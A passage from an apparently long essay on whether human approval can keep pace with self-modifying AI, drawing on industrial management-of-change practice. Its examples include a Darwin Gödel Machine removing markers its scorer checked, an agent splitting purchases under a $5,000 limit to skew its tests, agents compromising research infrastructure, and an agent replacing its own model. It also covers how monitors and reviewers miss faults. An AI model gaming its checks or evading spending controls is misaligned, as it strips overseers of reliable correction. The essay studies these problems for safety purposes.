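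An agent's envelope needs the same rule. If the parts agent could replace the 597 large test orders with orders for $50, every version would pass and the envelope would exclude nothing. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar when it removed the markers that its scoring program checked for.

The tests will need updating as prices rise and the plant finds new suppliers. A person should make these updates and approve the result as a new envelope.

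The agent can influence the tests even when they are write-protected. Suppose the developer builds each month's test orders from the agent's records. If the agent has begun to split large purchases into payments below $5,000, those records will contain few large orders, so the next tests will hardly check how it handles large purchases. The developer should instead use the plant staff's original requests, which show what people asked for before the agent acted.

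## Whether approval can keep pace with AI that changes itself

The seventh premise of the argument for applying MOC to AI is that approval can keep pace with the changes a system produces. A plant that makes 50 live edits a year needs about one approval a week. The best evidence on how fast AI systems produce changes comes from AI companies, where AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors.

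### How much of AI development AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic cautions that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, agents in the research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor by mid-August, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents worked less in total than the people did.

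Writing code is only part of building a model. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the research and development AI performs. Claude led about 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. The figure depends on Claude's own judgment, because one copy studied how staff carried out the tasks and another graded them.

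*What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct. But OpenAI found that over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents now complete 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

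Claude mostly changes code that helps produce a different model, and people decide whether to release that model. Some of its changes, such as fixes to Anthropic's website, affect no model. None of them involves a deployed system altering itself unaided, as Irregular's agent did when it replaced its own model. So the 80 percent figure shows how fast AI can produce changes, but not how many alter an AI system's behavior.

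The pace of change may well increase. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

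### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a system proposes 200 changes a day and each takes a person four hours to review. That is 800 hours of work a day, enough for 100 people who do nothing else. In general:

reviewers = changes a day × share that people review × hours per review / 8

| Changes a day | Share that people review | Hours per review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All | 4 | 100 |
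| 200 | All | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 2,000 | All | 4 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 10 |

Having people review only one change in ten does not reduce their workload if the system then produces ten times as many changes. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If review time grows with the number of lines, an engineer there who needed one hour a day to review a colleague's code in 2024 would now need eight hours.

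Each week, the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a person. At ten minutes each, reading the 50 takes a little over eight hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 417 people working 40-hour weeks. Most of these transcripts probably have nothing to do with self-modification, but a company that approved changes to its AI systems one by one would need the same kind of staff.

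The table also assumes that reviewers are never idle, which would cause long delays. Suppose one reviewer receives changes at random times, and reviews average four hours but vary widely. If *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and the review times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before a review starts is:

wait = 4 hours × u / (1 − u)

A change waits 4 hours on average for a reviewer who is busy half the time. The average wait rises to 36 hours if the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, and to 76 hours, or nine and a half working days, at 95 percent. Prompt approval therefore requires more reviewers than the table gives. If the system produces changes faster than the team can review them, the queue grows without limit.

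### What people do when approval is slow

Some people stop following a procedure that gets in their way, as operators at Esso's Rotterdam refinery did with the bypass procedure and Bayer's staff did with the pre-startup checks. A backlog of AI changes would put developers under similar pressure to skip approval.

Other people follow the procedure but stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93 percent of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. The decline in attention is more worrying than the approval rate, which doesn't by itself prove carelessness because most requests are presumably harmless. Users can also turn off all requests with a single setting, which Anthropic's *How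 we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes as unsafe in most situations.

A developer may therefore get better decisions by asking for fewer approvals. One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. It is safe, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability. Anthropic's auto mode instead uses classifiers, programs that determine which requests may proceed.

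### Sorting changes by risk

A developer can reserve human review for changes that could do serious harm. A person would review any change to the parts agent's permissions or spending check, while a new way of comparing prices would only have to pass the tests in a change envelope.

The sorting has to be very accurate. Suppose 2 of every 200 changes are harmful, there are 200 changes a day, and the sorting program sends nine in ten of the harmful ones to people. One harmful change would then skip human review every five days, or 73 a year. To bring this below one a year, the program would have to miss fewer than 1 in 730 harmful changes, and the reviewers would still have to catch every harmful change they received.

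Size is a poor basis for sorting changes, as CrowdStrike discovered when it treated a detection rule as mere data. Sorting by what a change can affect is more reliable, at least for scaffold code, because an ordinary program can check which files a change touches and which permissions it uses. But a weight update can affect everything the agent does, so a person would have to review every update. That is practical if the developer updates the weights once a month, but not if the agent updates them all day. Notes in the agent's memory can have equally broad effects and are far more frequent, so the developer has to rely on barriers such as the spending check instead.

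### Reviewing changes in batches

Reviewers can also approve several changes together. Suppose 20 changes take 10 hours to review as a batch and 80 hours to review one at a time. The 200 daily changes then need 12.5 reviewers instead of 100. Reviewers also see the combined effect of the changes in a batch, which they missed when they reviewed the vessel's three edits separately.

However, one bad change holds up the rest of its batch. If 1 percent of changes are harmful, a batch of 20 contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If a single change makes the batch fail its tests, the developer can find it in at most five rounds by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates. This search can fail if a combination of changes causes the harm, because each half may pass when tested separately.

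A batch also needs a reviewer who understands every change in it. Ten hours for 20 changes leaves half an hour for each, and the reviewer may come to give the batch as little attention as Claude Code users gave their hundredth approval request.

### Limiting the rate of change

A developer who cannot speed up review can limit the rate of changes. Ten reviewers who spend four hours on each change could review 20 of 200 changes a day. The other 180 would wait, or the agent would have to choose the best 20 to submit. This might lose much less than nine-tenths of the benefit, because many automatically generated changes probably have little value. But the agent would then control what its reviewers see, so the developer would still need to check a sample of the changes it left out.

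OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit of this kind for whole models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. One measure for these limits is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become considerably more capable in that stage without getting any closer to the limit.

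Researchers can also get around a limit by shifting work to systems it doesn't cover, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it added restrictions on a group of models called Astra after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59.2 percent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop.

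The restriction moved risky work to a more secure environment, as OpenAI intended, but it hardly reduced the total amount of training. A limit meant to give reviewers time to catch up has to cover every system they review.

### How far AI can review AI

Automated reviewers can keep pace with automated authors. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it merges. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

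Catching a third of these bugs is better than it sounds, since they had already got past the company's other checks. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes that its engineers missed in their own code, so the test mainly shows how well Claude finds people's errors. For AI that changes itself, it matters more how often Claude misses errors that Claude made. The result also doesn't include a false alarm rate. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5 percent of 198 sound changes a day, people would have to investigate about ten false alarms daily to find, on average, fewer than one of the two harmful changes.

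Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each catches a third of harmful changes.

| Number of reviewers | Missed if their mistakes are independent | Missed if they all have the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 67% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 67% |

Copies of one model are likely to fall between the last two columns. If the model cannot detect half of all harmful changes and each copy catches two-thirds of the rest, one copy still catches a third overall, but even twelve copies together miss half. A developer can estimate how much the reviewers' misses overlap by planting known faults in code the model wrote and counting how many each reviewer misses.

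A reviewer from another company or an earlier generation may have different blind spots, but an earlier model may be too weak to understand its successor's work. Anthropic gave agents a related research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when it is trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and the experiment did not test the review of code changes.

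### A coding agent inside an AI company

Even human reviewers can adopt an agent's mistakes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods for complex industrial systems to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. The analysis is based on public documents, so its findings describe how oversight is supposed to work and do not estimate how often it fails.

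In Carlucci and colleagues' model, a person decides whether to merge the agent's code. The agent explains its code, and the reviewer tends to check the code against that explanation instead of judging it independently. They argue that this affects careful reviewers too, because the explanation shapes what reviewers expect to find. A company could have reviewers record what the code does before they read the explanation, although this would take longer.

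The agent's mistakes can also enter the standard people use to judge its later work. Agents write code, tests and documentation, and they read the existing codebase before each new task. After some months, the tests may contain the same misunderstandings as the code. This is another reason to keep an agent's acceptance tests where it cannot edit them.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how oversight can weaken without any single failure. The number of changes grows while the number of reviewers stays fixed. Staff keep adding exceptions to permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure and reduce the same margin of safety. A new model can also replace the old one overnight, leaving the monitors tuned to the old model's behavior.

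Monitoring may also come too late. The public documents describe monitors that examined an agent's work about 30 minutes after it had finished. An agent that changed itself 100 times a day would make about two more changes in that time. Anthropic has since reported a monitor that checks actions before they take effect. In August 2026, it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about 1 in 47,000. Checks can therefore keep up with the agents, but these figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

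AI companies' published safety frameworks are vague about who can stop an AI system. Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand a model's use temporarily before an audit, but none with authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally, but OSHA's rule would require a plant's owner to settle this before any change.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies report the volume of agent-written changes relative to their reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of permission exceptions. An auditor would get the full figures in confidence, and the public would get a summary. The figures would show, before any accident, that a company was losing the ability to review its changes.

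### Refused releases and missing thresholds

Approval means little if nobody ever refuses a change. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that AI models were approaching the risk thresholds companies had set for themselves, so people had to learn to refuse releases. OpenAI refused one in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

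In MOC terms, OpenAI refused its own proposed change, at considerable cost. This is good evidence that people can still control major releases, which are infrequent enough for a company to spend thousands of hours on each. It provides little evidence on whether people can control the many smaller changes to code, data and training that go into a model, or how the company uses a model internally before release.

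Outside assessors have less power. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that case. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. An unfavorable functional safety assessment should hold up a change at a plant, but METR could only publish its objections. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

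It is also unclear when stricter approval should begin. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of the same project, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

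Setting thresholds by configuration makes sense, because the same model is more dangerous when it can write to its own weights. A threshold based only on the term "recursive self-improvement" would be hard to apply. Fortune notes that some AI companies use the term for any AI contribution to improving a model, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process. Developers crossed the threshold years ago under the first definition, but could let AI do 99 percent of the work without crossing it under the second.

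The US government has started to set deadlines for general oversight of AI companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might apply, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Auditors could find that a company's reviewers are overwhelmed, but they would not review the changes for them.

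### The cost of waiting

Slow approval delays good changes as well as bad ones. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. If each fix had taken four hours to review, ten reviewers would have needed 40 working days to approve them. A delay like that in security fixes leaves systems open to attack. Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and repairing them fast enough became the main difficulty.

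A plant can make urgent repairs quickly because they are rare and people know what each one is for. An AI developer could create a similar fast route for security fixes, installing each fix on a small group of machines first and rolling it back automatically if it fails. The developer would have to define these fixes narrowly, or agents and engineers would soon learn to describe routine changes as urgent.

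The competitive disadvantage of slowing down is harder to avoid. Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious companies catch up, and that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

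This is a reason to adopt common rules rather than to skip review. OSHA's MOC requirement applies to every covered plant in the United States, so a careful refinery doesn't lose business to an American competitor that saves time by ignoring it. The rule doesn't cover foreign refineries. This gap matters more for AI, because Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need companies in several countries to take part.

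In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a response to METR's study, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) treats the pace itself as the danger. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and points out that the companies could stop or that others could stop them. The extrapolation may be wrong, and Scribner reports that some critics see the recent milestones as a sign of automated coding rather than of impending disaster. But the case for slowing down holds even if the forecast is wrong, because a company that cannot tell which of its changes are harmful cannot know whether the extra speed is worth having.

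The companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and Kaplan writes that AI companies must avoid it unless humans oversee it. At a plant, a change waits until its review is finished. Likewise, the seventh premise can hold for AI if the developer slows the agent down when the review queue grows, instead of shortening the review.
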